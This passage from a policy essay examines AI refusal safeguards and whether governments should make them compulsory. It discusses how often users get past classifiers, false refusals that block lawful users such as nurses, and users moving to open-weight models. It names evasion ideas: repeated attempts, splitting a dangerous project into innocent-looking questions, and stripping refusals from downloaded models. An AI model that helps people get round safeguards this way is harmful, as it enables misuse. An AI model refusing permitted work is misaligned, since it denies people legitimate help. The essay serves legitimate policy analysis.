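Sharma and colleagues also tested 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get around the safeguards. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. That is a large improvement, but a determined user will try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who made 50 would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can suspend the account long before the fiftieth, whereas someone with a downloaded model can keep trying indefinitely.

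Tests with human attackers had similar results. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a version of the classifiers on eight questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying, and four succeeded on all eight. In tests of the newer version, attackers made 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to find a general way around the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. So a company can make its safeguards much harder to defeat, though nobody has shown that it can make them secure. A seven-hour task would discourage casual misuse, the equivalent of an office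 worker copying a $20 note, but not a committed attacker, who has much more to gain than such a counterfeiter.

Refusals can also vary by language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Testers who use only one language could therefore badly misjudge how often a model refuses.

### How exactly a forbidden target can be described

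AI systems have no equivalent of the signal that central banks print on banknotes.

| Target | What a program can recognise | What it usually can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Banknote | The central bank's signal | Whether the user has permission |
| Known illegal image | The fingerprint of a listed file | Whether the user is, for example, a police investigator |
| Sexual image of a real person | Nudity, realism and perhaps a face | Whether the person exists and has consented |
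| Dangerous technical advice | The subject and level of detail | Who is asking and what they will do with the answer |

Of the material a model might be required to refuse, a known illegal image is the most like a banknote. Organisations such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation keep lists of digital fingerprints of child abuse images, and a program can compare a file with the list without judging what the picture shows. Context hardly matters, though EU law allows for police work and authorised testing of AI systems.

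A fingerprint list can only match pictures that somebody has already found. A company can use it to clean training data and block uploads, but a newly generated picture has no match on the list, so a classifier has to assess its content.

The EU defines a forbidden sexual image of a real person quite precisely. The picture must realistically show specified intimate parts of an identifiable person, or that person in sexually explicit activity. Cartoonish and physically impossible bodies don't count. Editing an existing intimate picture doesn't count either, unless the change exposes more of the body or alters the sexual activity.

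A classifier can estimate whether a picture is realistic and explicit. Identifying the person is harder, because a program can't recognize a private person whose face it has never seen. The picture also doesn't show whether that person consented. A company can ask the person shown to prove their consent, or it can refuse every request to undress someone in a photograph. Refusing every request is simpler, but it would also block some people who had agreed to the picture, just as Photoshop blocked a designer who had the Bank of England's permission to reproduce its notes.

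Dangerous advice has no clear boundary. Someone who asks which household cleaners produce a poisonous gas when mixed may be a worried parent or a poisoner, and the correct answer is the same for both. A company can limit how much detail its model gives, but the right limit depends on what the person already knows. A user can also divide a dangerous project into questions that each look like ordinary chemistry or programming.

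Software flaws are an even harder case, because defenders need to find them before attackers do. In October 2026 China proposed restricting exports of AI tools that find such flaws. The same month, Moonshot defended open-weight models as a way for more organisations to inspect and secure their own software, AsiaOne reported. Both positions are reasonable, since attackers and defenders can use the same ability.

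Some of the political content that China restricts is defined even more vaguely. No test can establish whether an answer harms the national image, because that depends on what officials think the image should be.

### Why governments might make refusals compulsory

The best argument for compulsion is that it applies to careful and careless companies alike. Safeguards cost money to build and run, and false refusals annoy customers. If one company adds safeguards and its rival doesn't, users who want fewer refusals can move to the rival. Moonshot's cuts, for example, left K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's model on the hacking test, and anyone who wanted the higher-scoring model could choose DeepSeek's. Requiring safeguards of every company would remove that advantage.

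Campaigners also want to stop sexual deepfakes from being made. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German digital-rights organisation, argued that EU rules dealt mainly with their spread on platforms, while national laws varied widely. A duty on AI providers would close this gap. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead the negotiations, described the products as humiliating people "at scale" for profit, according to Tech Policy Press. The case for such a duty is strongest for "nudifier" services, whose providers make money from the abuse and have no reason to stop voluntarily.

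*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) makes a similar case for the United States. It argues that the June order set up much of what a good regulatory system would need, but should have made it mandatory.

Opponents can reply that voluntary cooperation already works. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test models before release since 2024. But those companies chose to cooperate, so their record is weak evidence about one that would refuse. Voluntary arrangements can also become less voluntary without a new law, as both companies found in June.

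### Censorship, lost uses and open-weight models

**Political censorship.** A government that can make models refuse requests about weapons can use the same method for requests about its critics. China's standard includes both in a single list of risks. It limits over-refusal by requiring models to answer questions about China's political system and history. But those answers must avoid the listed risks, so a model that always repeated the official account could pass both tests.

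The James Madison Institute warns that a regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of US politics, worries that officials could secretly require changes to what a model says before allowing its release. It gives no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out while the framework remains unpublished.

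Supporters of compulsion can answer that democratic laws can define their targets narrowly and allow court review. The preamble to the EU law calls its bans "closely tailored" because they cover only realistic pictures of identifiable people. This defence is convincing for that law, but much less so for unpublished demands. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any US licensing system should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. Just Security adds that mandatory licensing would need a statutory basis, which the June order did not claim.

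**Lost lawful uses.** False refusals affect people who have done nothing wrong, such as nurses asking about overdoses or programmers testing their own systems. Anthropic's 0.05% figure, which supporters can cite as evidence that the harm can be small, covers only a few weapons-related subjects. A law with 31 targets would probably produce many more errors. A government could reduce the harm by capping the rate of false refusals on ordinary traffic and requiring a quick way to appeal. China's standard sets a cap, but only for test questions, and the EU's new prohibitions contain no numerical limit.

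**Migration to open-weight models.** When a commercial chatbot refuses a request, users can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. If many do, the law may inconvenience law-abiding users while dangerous users move to unmonitored systems. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) makes the related argument that US limits on releasing advanced models could help Chinese competitors.

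The US government may also struggle to close this route. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have left it little room to regulate open-weight models. Even with a valid law, the government could not recall copies already on people's computers.

Supporters can reply that most people won't go to this trouble. Running the largest open-weight models takes expensive hardware, and many people who would misuse a convenient website lack the skill or patience to set up a model. This argument is stronger for nudifiers than for weapons. Most of the harm from nudifiers comes from large numbers of casual users, so a law that closes the easy websites could prevent much of the abuse. With weapons, a single skilled person who switches to an open-weight model could do enormous damage, no matter how many casual users the refusals deter.
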